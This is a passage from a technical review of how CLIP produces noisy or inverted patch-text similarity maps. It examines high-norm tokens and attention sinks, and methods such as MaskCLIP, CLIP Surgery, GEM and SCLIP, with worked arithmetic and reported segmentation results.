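In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues give a separate explanation for noisy activations. They made similarity maps for an empty text, which has only start and end markers, and found spots much like those in maps for real labels. They infer that CLIP's output contains "redundant features" that all texts share and that don't help identify any particular object.

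A little algebra shows how shared features could produce spots. Suppose every text vector $t$ is the sum of a part $c$ that all texts share and a part $d$ specific to the text. For a patch vector $p$,

$$p \cdot t = p \cdot c + p \cdot d$$

For example, a dog patch, a grass patch and a patch of empty sky might have shared parts of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20. The word "dog" adds 0.01 to the dog patch and nothing to the others, so the totals are 0.11, 0.12 and 0.20. The sky patch becomes an isolated spot, and the grass scores slightly higher than the dog. Subtracting the shared part leaves only the 0.01 on the dog. So in principle, the shared part could contribute to both the highlighted background and the isolated spots.

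Li and colleagues also compared whole maps on PASCAL Context. They measured how much the map for a label differed, on average, from the map for the empty text and from a blank map of zeros. The label maps were closer to the empty-text map, but this is weak evidence that the two are similar. Even two unrelated maps with random values between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, while each differs from a blank map by a half.

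The example images are more persuasive, because a spot that stays in place when the text is empty can't be evidence of the object named in the text. The finding doesn't explain why the spots fall on those particular patches.

### High-norm tokens

Research on vision Transformers in general offers an answer. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that many models have a few "high-norm" patch tokens, whose vectors are unusually long. The team studied these tokens mainly in DINOv2, DINO's successor. In its largest version, about 2 percent of tokens had vectors roughly ten times the usual length. These tokens emerged around the middle layers, mostly on patches that looked like their neighbors, such as uniform background.

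The researchers then trained linear models to read information from single tokens. The models correctly predicted a patch's position in the image 41.7 percent of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8 percent from a high-norm token. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. On a dataset of aircraft types, however, the models identified the aircraft from a single high-norm token in 79.1 percent of images, compared with 17.1 percent from an ordinary token and 87.3 percent from the class token.

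Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models reuse tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. If so, a highlight on such a patch doesn't mean the patch itself shows anything relevant.

To test the idea, they trained models, including an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, with extra tokens called registers that don't belong to any patch. With registers, the OpenCLIP model had no high-norm patch tokens, and its accuracy on ImageNet without further training was about the same (60.1 percent, compared with 59.9 without registers). CLIP-style training can therefore produce a classifier that is about as accurate without high-norm patch tokens. But the model with registers was trained separately, so this result is weaker evidence about what the spots do in an existing CLIP.

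### Moving and masking the spots

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, ran a more direct test on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 that was already trained. They found that the high-norm tokens emerge after the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at those positions. They selected ten such neurons from the layers up to layer 5 and intervened as follows:

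1. Find each neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image.
2. Copy that activation to a patch of the researchers' choice.
3. Set the neuron's activation to zero at every other position.

The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's attention. Giving randomly selected neurons the same high activations didn't have this effect. This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons determines where the spots appear in the attention map.

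Jiang and colleagues then added one token outside the image and moved the high activations there. The model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. When they set the activations to zero instead, accuracy dropped by about 20 percent. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these large activations, but they don't have to be on a patch of the image.

Moving them also made raw attention maps match objects better. On ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU rose from 34.7 to 40.0 percent and mAP from 79.2 to 82.1, although pixel accuracy fell from 76.0 to 74.2. These maps don't depend on the text prompt, so the result doesn't show that the same change would clean up a similarity map.

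In another experiment, the team tested OpenAI's CLIP on photographs of objects with misleading words written on them, like the apple labeled "iPod". They moved the high activations onto the patches with the words. The words misled CLIP in 50.5 percent of cases before this change and 7.5 percent after it, about the same as when the words were painted over (7.6 percent). The high activations seem to wipe out what a patch shows, which supports the claim that high-norm tokens hold little local information.

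Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, studied the same kind of token in CLIP's ViT-L/14. They call these tokens attention sinks because all the other tokens direct a large share of their attention to them. An image usually had only two or three very large ones. When they masked a sink in the middle layers, another token grew and took over its role, so erasing the patch under a spot might just create a spot somewhere else.

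Lu and colleagues suggest that candidate sinks suppress one another in the middle layers until only a few remain. Their evidence is that the value vectors of these tokens tend to point away from those of competing tokens. This explanation fits their observations, but it is less firmly established than the takeover, which they produced by intervening.

In the final layers, they could replace the sinks with nearby ordinary tokens without new ones emerging. This improved retrieval. The table shows how often the correct match came first, in percent:

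| Test | Original CLIP | Sinks masked |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, finding the image | 35.33 | 37.47 |
| COCO, finding the text | 56.06 | 57.74 |
| Flickr30k, finding the image | 65.20 | 66.96 |
| Flickr30k, finding the text | 85.10 | 87.40 |

Masking sinks helps, while zeroing the activations behind high-norm tokens does a lot of damage, probably because of when each intervention happens. Jiang and colleagues intervened before the high-norm tokens had formed, while Lu and colleagues waited until after the middle layers, where the sinks are useful. By the final layers, the sinks mainly take attention away from patches that the class token could still use.

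### Large weights on small values

Sinks probably add less to the score than their attention weights suggest. Lu and colleagues found that the value vectors of sinks are much smaller than average once the sinks have formed. Similarly, Darcet and colleagues found that the spots in their OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 were visible in the queries and keys but not in the values. This would also explain why registers didn't help that model in a test that used the values to find objects without labels. On VOC 2007, its success rate fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent.

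Suppose a sink has an attention weight of 0.5, and its value would raise the score by 0.01 per unit of attention. A dog patch has a weight of 0.02, and its value would raise the score by 0.4 per unit. The sink contributes 0.005 to the score and the dog patch contributes 0.008, but a raw attention map would make the sink 25 times as bright. Maps that take the values into account should therefore have fewer isolated spots caused by sinks.

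Although the sink contributes little, it still has an influence because it leaves only half of the attention for everything else. The retrieval results suggest that this mildly harms ViT-L/14. A map that removes the spot shows more clearly where the class token gets its information, but it hides why the token doesn't get more.

### Which claims hold for other models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims about high-norm tokens on more models, including the ordinary image classifier DeiT3 and two hierarchical Transformers, Swin and PVT, which combine patches into a coarser grid in later layers.

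| Claim by Darcet and colleagues | Result of the 2026 check |
|---|---|
| Spots are high-norm tokens | True of the largest DINOv2, but other models can have spots in attention maps without high norms |
| High-norm tokens come with large models | They also occur in small ones, including OpenCLIP's base model |
| They appear where patches resemble their neighbors | Holds for OpenCLIP, DeiT3 and the largest DINOv2; weak in Swin and absent in PVT |
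| They hold global information and little local information | Mostly holds for the same three models, but not for Swin or PVT |
| Registers remove them without harming performance | Holds for DINOv2, the only family tested with registers |

OpenCLIP's base model had at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. A classifier trained on its high-norm tokens reached 69.48 percent on ImageNet, compared with 59.22 for ordinary tokens, and high-norm tokens were much worse for reconstructing pixels. The position test was less clear, since the exact position was predicted slightly more often from high-norm tokens (8.19 percent against 6.76) but with a larger average error. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the origin of these tokens an open question. Jiang and colleagues found neurons that explain how the tokens arise in a trained model, but not why training produces such neurons.

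### One phenomenon or several

High-norm tokens are unlikely to be the main cause of opposite maps. CLIP's ResNets also produce opposite maps, but they have no Transformer layers where such tokens could build up before the final pooling. The encoder that started from DINO also produced an opposite map, although Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in DINO.

The isolated spots are also too few to explain the contrasts measured for ViT-B/16, which are between −17 and −23 percent. Suppose an object covers 56 of 196 patches, and four of the 140 background patches have a heat of 1 while all other patches have 0. The background's average heat is then 4/140, which gives a contrast of about −3 percent.

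The two explanations for spots, however, could describe the same thing. If a high-norm token holds information about the whole image, its direction may resemble that of CLIP's image vector. It could then match many texts, perhaps even an empty text, better than an ordinary patch does. High-norm tokens would then be a source of the shared features that Li and colleagues noticed. Their length alone wouldn't create hot spots in a similarity map, because the cosine divides by the vector's length. One could test this connection by moving the high activations to an added token and checking whether the spots disappear from the empty-text map.

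Most papers on CLIP explanations use ViT-B/16, and the evidence for this model size differs between OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's versions. Li and colleagues measured opposite maps on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and flipped them with two interventions, so that fault is well documented in that model. The detailed work on high-norm tokens at this size used OpenCLIP models, so it applies most directly to the OpenCLIP maps in the LeGrad paper. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 probably has the same kind of token, since moving the high activations also worked on an OpenAI CLIP model, but the spots in its similarity maps could still have another source.

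## How do MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery change the attention?

The class token draws on each patch's value vector in the last attention layer, so that vector affects CLIP's score, but the patch's final vector does not. One way to repair a patch-text similarity map is therefore to compare the text with the patches' value vectors instead of their final vectors. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (Zhou, Loy and Dai, 2021) does this with a modification called MaskCLIP. CLIP Surgery (Li et al., 2023) keeps an attention step but computes its weights from the value vectors.

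Zhou and colleagues first tried training a segmentation network with CLIP's text vectors as its classifier, using outlines of 15 of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes. The network reached an mIoU of 83.4 percent on those classes but only 3.7 percent on the other five. They suspected that training had broken the link between CLIP's image features and its text vectors, so they looked for a way to modify CLIP without changing its weights.

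### Comparing values with the text

CLIP's ResNet models are the simplest case, because nothing follows the attention pooling except a linear layer $F$. The weights $a_i$ sum to 1, so it makes no difference whether $F$ comes after the sum or before it:

$$u = F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i\,F(v_i)$$

The image vector is thus a weighted average of the vectors $F(v_i)$, one for each grid position. MaskCLIP drops the queries, the keys and the weights they produce, and scores position $i$ by the cosine between $F(v_i)$ and the text vector. It turns the value projection and $F$ into 1 × 1 convolutions, each of which applies the same matrix at every position.

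Zhou and colleagues reason that CLIP's pooling can only work if each $F(v_i)$ already matches words for what is at that position. The equation doesn't guarantee this, since training only compared the average with a text, but their results suggest it is largely true. The table shows mIoU in percent.

| Encoder and method | PASCAL Context | COCO Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unmodified outputs | 8.3 | 4.6 |
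| ResNet-50, MaskCLIP | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| ViT-B/16, unmodified outputs | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16, MaskCLIP | 21.7 | 12.5 |
| ViT-B/16, MaskCLIP with both refinements | 25.5 | 14.6 |

These numbers are low partly because each pixel gets the best match among all the dataset's labels (59 for PASCAL Context), whereas the localization tests in earlier sections score one label's map at a time. But the task compares labels at the same patch, so a spot that appears in every label's map doesn't lower the score. MaskCLIP can therefore segment fairly well and still produce spotty maps. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023), which presents a later segmentation method built on MaskCLIP, describes MaskCLIP's outputs as noisy.

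The cosine may be one source of this noise because it divides by vector length. Attention sinks have unusually small value vectors, which limits how much they add to CLIP's score. But in a cosine, a patch with the tiny vector (0.02, 0) matches the text (1, 0) as well as a patch with (2, 0) does.

Key smoothing, the first refinement in the last row of the table, uses the discarded keys. It replaces each patch's predictions with a sum of the predictions from all patches, weighted by how similar their keys are to that patch's key. This makes the maps less noisy, but a few labels can dominate, and in one failure case every pixel was labeled "horse". The second refinement, prompt denoising, removes any label whose confidence stays below 0.5 everywhere in the image.

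On a Transformer, MaskCLIP also adds the layer's input back to each patch, as the residual connection would, so the map includes the information already in the patch's token. Accounts differ on what else MaskCLIP changes and why it helps. In *Grounding Everything*, Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023) describe MaskCLIP as also removing the last feed-forward network, and they credit that removal with correcting the opposite map. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the attention, since CLIP's training never used the patches' own queries in that layer.

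### How close this is to Grad-ECLIP

MaskCLIP needs no gradients, but it computes almost the same quantity as Grad-ECLIP's $w \cdot v_i$. Suppose that every step after the attention output is linear, and write $p_i = F(v_i)$ for patch $i$'s value after those steps. Putting the gradient of the cosine into $w$ gives

$$w \cdot v_i = \frac{\|p_i\|}{\|u\|}\Big(\cos(p_i, t) - s\,\cos(p_i, u)\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is MaskCLIP's map. The second subtracts the patch's similarity to the whole image vector, multiplied by the score. This is needed because adding to the image vector along its own direction makes it longer without turning it toward the text. If the target were the plain dot product $u \cdot t$, this term and the division by $\|u\|$ would disappear, and $w \cdot v_i$ would equal $p_i \cdot t$.

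The second term can change how patches rank. Suppose the score is 0.3 and two patches have vectors $p_i$ of the same length. The first has a cosine of 0.25 with the text and 0.9 with the image vector, and the second has cosines of 0.22 and 0.5. MaskCLIP gives the first patch a slightly higher value. The expression in brackets is −0.02 for the first and 0.07 for the second, so the gradient gives the second a higher value.

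Neither calculation uses CLIP's attention weight for the patch. Grad-ECLIP then multiplies by its loosened weight, while MaskCLIP applies no weight, so MaskCLIP is similar to the Grad-ECLIP variant with $\lambda_i = 1$. In a real Transformer they also differ because $w$ depends on the slope of the feed-forward network and the normalization, while MaskCLIP sends the value directly to the final projection.

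### Pooling one region at a time

Li, Shakhnarovich and Yeh (2022) arrived at the same value vectors in a different way in *Adapting CLIP For Phrase Localization Without Further Training*. They wanted to draw a box around whatever a phrase describes, and they asked what CLIP's pooling would return if it were given only part of the image.

For a ResNet, Li, Shakhnarovich and Yeh let a single grid position replace the averaged query and attend only to itself. The softmax then runs over two identical entries, each gets a weight of 0.5, and the result is exactly that position's value. They present this as a mathematical justification for what Zhou and colleagues had found by experiment. It does show that the value is a natural output of CLIP's pooling, which would also return it if every grid position held the same features. But CLIP's training pooled whole photographs, so whether such a vector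 matches the right words is still an empirical question.

For a Transformer, they change the attention in every layer:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighboring pixels with similar colors.
2. Make one copy of the class token for each superpixel.
3. In each layer, let a copy attend only to itself and to the patches in its superpixel. The patch tokens and the original class token carry on as usual.
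4. Compare each copy's final vector with the text, and give the whole superpixel that heat.

They repeat this with 100 to 600 superpixels and average the maps. The copies have an advantage over MaskCLIP because they are class tokens, so they use the kind of query that CLIP's training optimized. However, the patch tokens that the copies read have already exchanged information with the entire image. The maps' sharp outlines come from the superpixels, so they show where colors change in the photograph, not how precisely CLIP locates anything.

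On Flickr30k Entities, where a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, this heat-map method reached an accuracy of 41.54 percent with ViT-B/16 and 43.80 percent with ViT-L/14. Zhou and colleagues' features from ResNet-50 reached 34.26 percent, and a higher-resolution version reached 34.30 percent. A simpler method, which cuts out 200 candidate boxes, runs each through unmodified ViT-L/14 and keeps the best match, reached only 4.21 percent. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the heat-map method had a penalty for large boxes that the researchers tuned on validation images, and the cropping method had no such correction.

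Li, Shakhnarovich and Yeh found that a finer grid of patches helped on the Transformers. They doubled the grid's resolution by cutting overlapping patches from the image, which raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 29.26 to 35.70 percent on a set of less common objects.

### Value-value attention

MaskCLIP treats each patch separately. CLIP Surgery lets patches share information again, but only in proportion to how similar their values are. Li and colleagues call this consistent self-attention. The output at patch $i$ is

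$$o_i = \sum_j b_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, v_i \cdot v_j)}{\sum_m \exp(\kappa\, v_i \cdot v_m)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the model's own scaling factor. Compared with ordinary attention, the only change is that $v_i \cdot v_j$ replaces $q_i \cdot k_j$. It is meant to correct the links between unlike regions that the researchers blame for opposite maps.

Suppose an image has three patches. Two lie on the object, with values $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.8, 0.2)$, and one lies on the background, with value $c = (0, 1)$. The text vector is $(1, 0)$ and $\kappa$ is 2. To keep the arithmetic short, we take the cosine of the output and the text vector without further projections.

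| Patch and type of attention | Weights on a, b, c | Output | Cosine with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, query-key | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | (0.18, 0.82) | 0.21 |
| c, query-key | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | (0.81, 0.19) | 0.97 |
| a, value-value | 0.55, 0.37, 0.07 | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.98 |
| c, value-value | 0.10, 0.15, 0.75 | (0.22, 0.78) | 0.27 |

With query-key attention, the object patch's output comes mostly from background values and vice versa, so the map is inverted even though the values are correct. The query-key weights in this example were chosen to produce that result and don't come from a real CLIP model. The value-value weights are computed from the formula. For patch a, the dot products with the three values are 1, 0.8 and 0, and multiplying by $\kappa = 2$ gives 2, 1.6 and 0 before the softmax.

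In this example, MaskCLIP would give a and c cosines of 1 and 0, a stronger contrast than value-value attention gives. Averaging over similar patches only helps when single patches are unreliable, for instance when a patch in the middle of a dog matches "dog" poorly but its neighbors match it well. How widely the averaging reaches depends on $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is zero, every patch gets the same average and the map is flat. When it is very high, each patch's average comes almost entirely from the one value with which the patch has the largest product.

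Li and colleagues argue that this largest product is always the patch's product with itself, followed by those with similar patches. That would be true of cosines, but the formula uses dot products, which also grow with the vectors' lengths. In the example, patch b has a product of 0.68 with itself and 0.8 with patch a, whose vector is longer, so it gives patch a more weight than it gives itself. This is harmless when the longer vector belongs to the same object. But a long value vector on the background could get weight from patches that resemble it only slightly.

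Adding the same vector to every value and subtracting it after the weighted sum doesn't change CLIP's output, but it can change the map from value-value attention, as with attention gradients. In the example, a shift of (0, 2) makes patch a give 75 percent of its weight to the background, and its cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.27. MaskCLIP's map doesn't change as long as $F$ includes the subtraction. So how well value-value attention works depends partly on where CLIP's training happened to place the values, which the model's output doesn't determine.

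### A second path beside the model

The simplest version of CLIP Surgery replaces the attention in the last layer only. Extending the replacement to earlier layers causes trouble, because each layer then receives tokens unlike those it was trained on, and the differences build up. Li and colleagues avoid this with a second path. The original model runs exactly as before. From layer 7 onward, the second path collects what value-value attention would produce from the tokens of the original path:

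$$\hat{x} = x_7 + \sum_{l \ge 7} g_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ are the tokens that layer $l$ normally receives, and $g_l$ is its value-value attention followed by its output projection. The method then compares the patch tokens in $\hat{x}$ with the text. The second path doesn't feed back into the first, so CLIP's score stays the same.

The second path also skips the feed-forward networks, which the researchers suspected were pushing features toward wrong labels. The sum leaves out only their direct contributions, since the tokens $x_l$ already contain what earlier feed-forward networks added.

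An ablation on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16 tests these choices:

| Change | mSC (%) |
|---|---|
| None | −16.73 |
| Value-value attention in the last layer | 29.13 |
| Value-value attention in many layers, one path | −7.73 |
| Many layers, two paths | 32.30 |
| Two paths, feed-forward outputs only | −4.28 |
| Two paths, attention outputs only | 34.32 |

About 90 percent of the total improvement comes from changing the last layer. The second path makes it workable to change more layers, but the finished method is only 5.19 points better than the one-layer version. On COCO, moving the starting layer anywhere between 1 and 10 changed mSC by only 0.42 points, so a good map doesn't depend on the analysis of individual layers that led Li and colleagues to choose layer 7.

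The ResNet results support the same interpretation. These models have only one attention layer, the final pooling, so a longer second path would have no other attention outputs to collect. The full method still raises ResNet-50's score on PASCAL Context from −14.02 to 32.44.

The evidence for leaving out the feed-forward networks is weaker. The last row of the table matches the result of the complete method, which includes feature surgery, the step described next. In a separate ablation, the new attention without feature surgery scored 31.15. Most likely all the modified rows include feature surgery, in which case leaving out the feed-forward networks gains two points. If the row with 32.30 does not include it, that score should be compared with 31.15, and leaving out the networks made the map slightly worse.

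### Subtracting what the texts share

Feature surgery deals with the noisy activations that appear in the map for every text, including an empty one. Li and colleagues describe it channel by channel. They multiply each patch vector by each text vector entry by entry, average the products over the texts, subtract that average, and add up the channels. Because all these steps are linear, the result is the same as subtracting an average text vector. For patch $i$ and text $j$ out of $N$, with all vectors at length 1,

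$$S_{ij} = p_i \cdot (t_j - \bar{t}), \qquad \bar{t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \omega_k\, t_k$$

where $p_i$ is now the projected patch vector from the second path. The weights $\omega_k$ average 1 and are larger for texts that match the whole image well, because a dominant object can leak into the maps for other labels. In practice they are nearly equal. They come from a softmax that multiplies the cosines by only 2, so a label with a cosine of 0.28 counts just 1.22 times as much as one with 0.18.

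In the earlier example of a spot in the sky, the patches for dog, grass and sky scored 0.11, 0.12 and 0.20 for the text "dog". Say the only other label is "car", and the same patches score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 for it. With equal weights, the averages are 0.105, 0.12 and 0.20. Subtracting these from the "dog" scores leaves 0.005 on the dog and zero elsewhere, so the map for "dog" now peaks on the dog.

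The map for "car" becomes −0.005, 0 and 0, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 makes the grass and sky look bright even though the picture has no car. The map for one text also now depends on the other texts in the list, as with the softmax target for Grad-CAM. If the second label were "puppy" and matched the patches exactly as "dog" does, the subtraction would remove the dog too.

When there is only one text, there is no list to average, so Li and colleagues subtract the response to an empty text instead. But the demo in the released code, xmed-lab's *CLIP Surgery*, passes an empty string to the function that puts labels into prompt templates. The text it uses is therefore probably closer to "a photo of a" with the noun missing than to an empty text.

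At any one patch, feature surgery subtracts the same amount from every label, so the best-matching label stays the same. It can't change a segmentation that gives each pixel its top label, and Li and colleagues leave it out there. It does change which patches are hottest in a given label's map. A second ablation on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16 separates its effect from that of the new attention and second path, which they call architecture surgery:

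| Method | mSC (%) | mIoU (%) | Multi-label mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.73 | 15.76 | 47.09 |
| Architecture surgery | 31.15 | 43.47 | 47.09 |
| Architecture and feature surgery | 34.32 | 46.28 | 52.61 |

Architecture surgery accounts for 27.71 of the 30.52 points gained in mIoU, and feature surgery for the remaining 2.81. Removing a few isolated spots would be expected to add little, since they cover little of the image. But the ablation doesn't include feature surgery on the original architecture, so it doesn't show whether features shared by all texts also contribute to the opposite map.

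The last column is for a different task, in which CLIP predicts which of many labels apply to an image. This task uses the class token from the original path, so architecture surgery doesn't affect the result. Feature surgery raises the result by 5.52 points, and on another dataset, NUS-Wide, it raises ViT-B/16 from 35.58 to 47.19 percent. Some images apparently match all texts better than other images do, and correcting for this helps. So the shared part is in the image vector that CLIP uses for its score, as well as in the patch outputs.

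### Localization on five encoders

The main experiment compares the full method with the original patch-text similarity map on all five encoders. Each cell shows mIoU in percent before and after surgery.

| Encoder | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.18 → 66.05 | 17.78 → 53.85 | 16.98 → 38.50 | 10.53 → 29.24 |
| ResNet-101 | 28.17 → 65.51 | 18.06 → 52.51 | 17.52 → 38.03 | 10.66 → 29.89 |
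| ViT-B/32 | 28.05 → 59.24 | 17.56 → 51.14 | 16.37 → 40.10 | 10.15 → 29.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.87 → 62.41 | 17.36 → 55.78 | 15.76 → 46.28 | 9.74 → 35.23 |
| ViT-L/14 | 27.89 → 61.72 | 17.24 → 54.47 | 15.62 → 42.71 | 9.64 → 37.67 |

The average gains are 34.96, 35.95, 24.67 and 22.11 points. After surgery, every mSC value is positive, ranging from 28.11 to 44.60 percent. The ResNets do best on ImageNet-S50, where most photographs show one main object. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, which have finer grids, do best on the more crowded scenes of PASCAL Context and COCO. ViT-B/16 has better maps than ViT-L/14, the largest Transformer, on three of the four datasets.

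These gains look larger than they are because the original map highlights the background instead of the object. Its mIoU is so low that almost any map that highlights the object would be a large improvement. On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, RCLIP, which only reverses the original map, raises mIoU from 15.76 to 33.25 percent, more than half of the way to CLIP Surgery's 46.28. The remaining 13 points are a fairer measure of what the new attention and feature surgery add, and they are still a substantial gain.

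CLIP Surgery also scores higher than the best alternatives in the comparison. With ViT-B/16, it scores 3.8 points higher than ECLIP, which requires extra training, on ImageNet-S50 and 15.9 points higher on PASCAL Context. With ResNet-50, it scores 3.8 points higher than gScoreCAM on both datasets and 16.3 points higher on COCO. Unlike gScoreCAM, it requires no backward pass or masked copies of the image, so one run of the image encoder is enough for any number of texts.

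The most direct comparison with MaskCLIP is on segmentation, where feature surgery plays no part. Li and colleagues reran MaskCLIP with ViT-B/16 under their own settings, without its two refinements:

| Dataset | MaskCLIP mIoU (%) | CLIP Surgery mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL Context | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| COCO Stuff | 15.3 | 21.9 |
| Cityscapes | 22.7 | 31.4 |

Using the values directly already gives a usable segmentation, and combining similar values improves it by roughly 7 to 9 points. CLIP Surgery also uses several layers, which may explain part of the difference.

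The maps can also guide other models. Segment Anything (SAM) outlines whatever object a user clicks on. Li and colleagues replace the clicks with points where the map exceeds 0.8, and mark the background with an equal number of the lowest-scoring points. CLIP's coarse grid matters less because SAM draws the outline, but a single high-scoring point in the wrong place can make SAM segment the wrong thing.

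CLIP Surgery is still used as an explanation method. Betti, Ricke and colleagues used it in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) to study models that turn geographic coordinates into vectors. They chose it over Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM's maps are noisy and highlight the background, and over ECLIP because CLIP Surgery needs no training. These reasons concern appearance and convenience, not whether the map shows what the model relied on.

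A second team, Bousselham and colleagues, reproduced the main effect in *Grounding Everything*. Replacing query-key attention with value-value attention raised segmentation mIoU from 10.4 to 41.9 percent on PASCAL VOC and from 7.7 to 30.5 percent on PASCAL Context. The team also remarks that it was unclear how CLIP Surgery's extra path produces its improvement.

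## Is value-value attention special, or do other changes to attention work as well?

CLIP Surgery compares value vectors with each other. In *Grounding Everything*, Bousselham and colleagues also tried comparing queries with queries and keys with keys, and all three options worked about equally well. They call the general form self-self attention because both sides of each comparison come from the same projection. Later papers changed other parts of the last layer, and comparing their results helps separate the possible causes of a cleaner map.

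Nearly all of these papers aim at segmentation, so their mIoU scores measure localization, not faithfulness.

### Queries, keys and values

The Grounding Everything Module (GEM) keeps CLIP Surgery's second path and changes the attention inside it. Let $x_i$ be the token at patch $i$ and $W$ the layer's query, key or value projection. GEM scales each projected token to length 1 and computes

$$p_i = \frac{W x_i}{\|W x_i\|}, \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{\exp(p_i \cdot p_j/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(p_i \cdot p_m/\tau)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j b_{ij}\,v_j$$

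GEM always averages the value vectors, whichever projection sets the weights. The table shows mIoU in percent for ViT-B/16, first with plain dot products and then with the normalization and the temperature $\tau$.

| Comparison | PASCAL VOC, plain | PASCAL VOC, normalized | PASCAL Context, plain | PASCAL Context, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key (original CLIP) | 10.4 | – | 7.7 | – |
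| Value-value | 41.9 | 44.4 | 30.5 | 31.9 |
| Key-key | 43.9 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Query-query | 43.8 | 44.7 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| All three combined | 43.1 | 45.1 | 30.7 | 32.3 |

Value-value attention is the weakest of the three in most columns, though never by more than 2 points. All three are at least 22 points above original CLIP.

Normalization keeps a long vector from getting a large weight from patches that barely resemble it. It helps value-value attention most, and after it, the three types score within half a point of each other. But it turns the dot products into cosines, which are at most 1, so without a low temperature the softmax would give patches nearly equal weights. GEM sets the temperature $\tau$ to $\sqrt{d}$ divided by the average length of the tokens before projection. If $\sqrt{d}$ is 8 and the average length is 16, $\tau$ is 0.5, and a patch with a cosine of 1 gets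 2.7 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.5. Bousselham and colleagues tried multiples of this value, and none did better on either dataset.

The last row of the table combines the outputs of all three types. The GEM paper divides their sum by 2, while *VideoGEM* (Vogel, Bousselham and colleagues, 2025) divides it by 3 when restating the method. The divisor matters because GEM adds the result to a residual connection, and dividing by 2 instead of 3 gives the attention output 1.5 times as much weight in that addition. If the map used only the attention output, the divisor would make no difference, because a cosine ignores length.

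GEM also did well when tested on one label's map at a time. On OpenImagesV7, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the original similarity map had an mIoU of 27.6 percent, MaskCLIP 42.0, CLIP Surgery 47.8 and GEM 50.9. With an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, GEM had 49.9 percent, close to the 48.38 reported for LeGrad with the same type of model. So modified attention can locate objects about as well as a good gradient method, and it needs only a forward pass.

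### Why similar patches move closer together

Bousselham and colleagues attribute the improvement to clustering. Self-self attention replaces each vector with an average weighted toward similar vectors, so vectors that start close together end up even closer. For example, with $\tau = 0.5$, one round of averaging turns three unit vectors from angles of 0, 30 and 90 degrees to about 17, 28 and 69 degrees. The gap between the first two shrinks by almost two thirds, but the gap between the second and third shrinks by only about one third.

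GEM can repeat this averaging before it applies the weights to the values. PASCAL Context did best with one repetition (32.6 percent, against 31.5 with none) and PASCAL VOC with two (46.2 against 45.1). A third lowered both scores. The researchers point out that a VOC image has 1.5 classes on average and a Context image 4.8, so merging many patches does less harm on VOC. (They say they used one repetition throughout, but their main VOC result is the 46.2 that belongs to two.)

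In a simulation with 20 random vectors, more repetitions and higher temperatures produced fewer, larger clusters. This confirms that the operation groups vectors, but random vectors can't show whether the groups match objects. On real VOC images, GEM increased the contrast between object and background patches.

Their other argument is less convincing. They say that a projection must bring tokens closer together for clustering to work, and they measured each projection's largest stretching factor, which averaged 0.51 for values, 0.63 for keys and 0.66 for queries. All three are below 1, as the argument requires. But these factors can't explain why GEM works, because multiplying a projection matrix by 10 would also multiply its factor by 10, while normalization would cancel the change and leave GEM's attention weights unchanged.

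Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023), in *SCLIP*, tested how much the projection matters at all. Their method leaves the rest of the last layer alone and replaces its attention weights with the sum of two sets:

$$\text{softmax}\big(q_i \cdot q_j/\sqrt{d}\big) + \text{softmax}\big(k_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)$$

This gave 59.1 percent on PASCAL VOC. Comparing the tokens directly, with no projection, gave 57.5 percent, and a single random matrix gave 57.1. Even a projection trained on 64 labeled images reached only 60.4.

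Random projections roughly preserve which vectors are similar, so all these versions probably group the tokens in much the same way. Tokens from the same object must already be similar when they enter the last layer. Self-self attention uses that similarity, and the choice of projection hardly matters.

Original CLIP makes poor use of this information. In one of SCLIP's examples, CLIP's patch outputs matched the correct labels, "flamingo" and "water", but with their locations swapped. Wang and colleagues also found that last-layer attention maps looked very similar across patches. Sharpening the query-key attention raised the VOC score only from 18.8 to 21.7 percent at best, and it lowered the scores on the other two datasets. So the main problem is which patches receive attention, not how widely it spreads.

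### The residual connection matters about as much

In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept CLIP's original attention weights and compared the text separately with the last layer's attention output and with its residual connection. On COCO-Stuff, the attention output alone had an mIoU of 11.6 percent, the residual alone 0.01 percent, and their sum 4.4 percent. Random labels would probably beat 0.01 percent, so the residual may be giving most patches the same few wrong labels.

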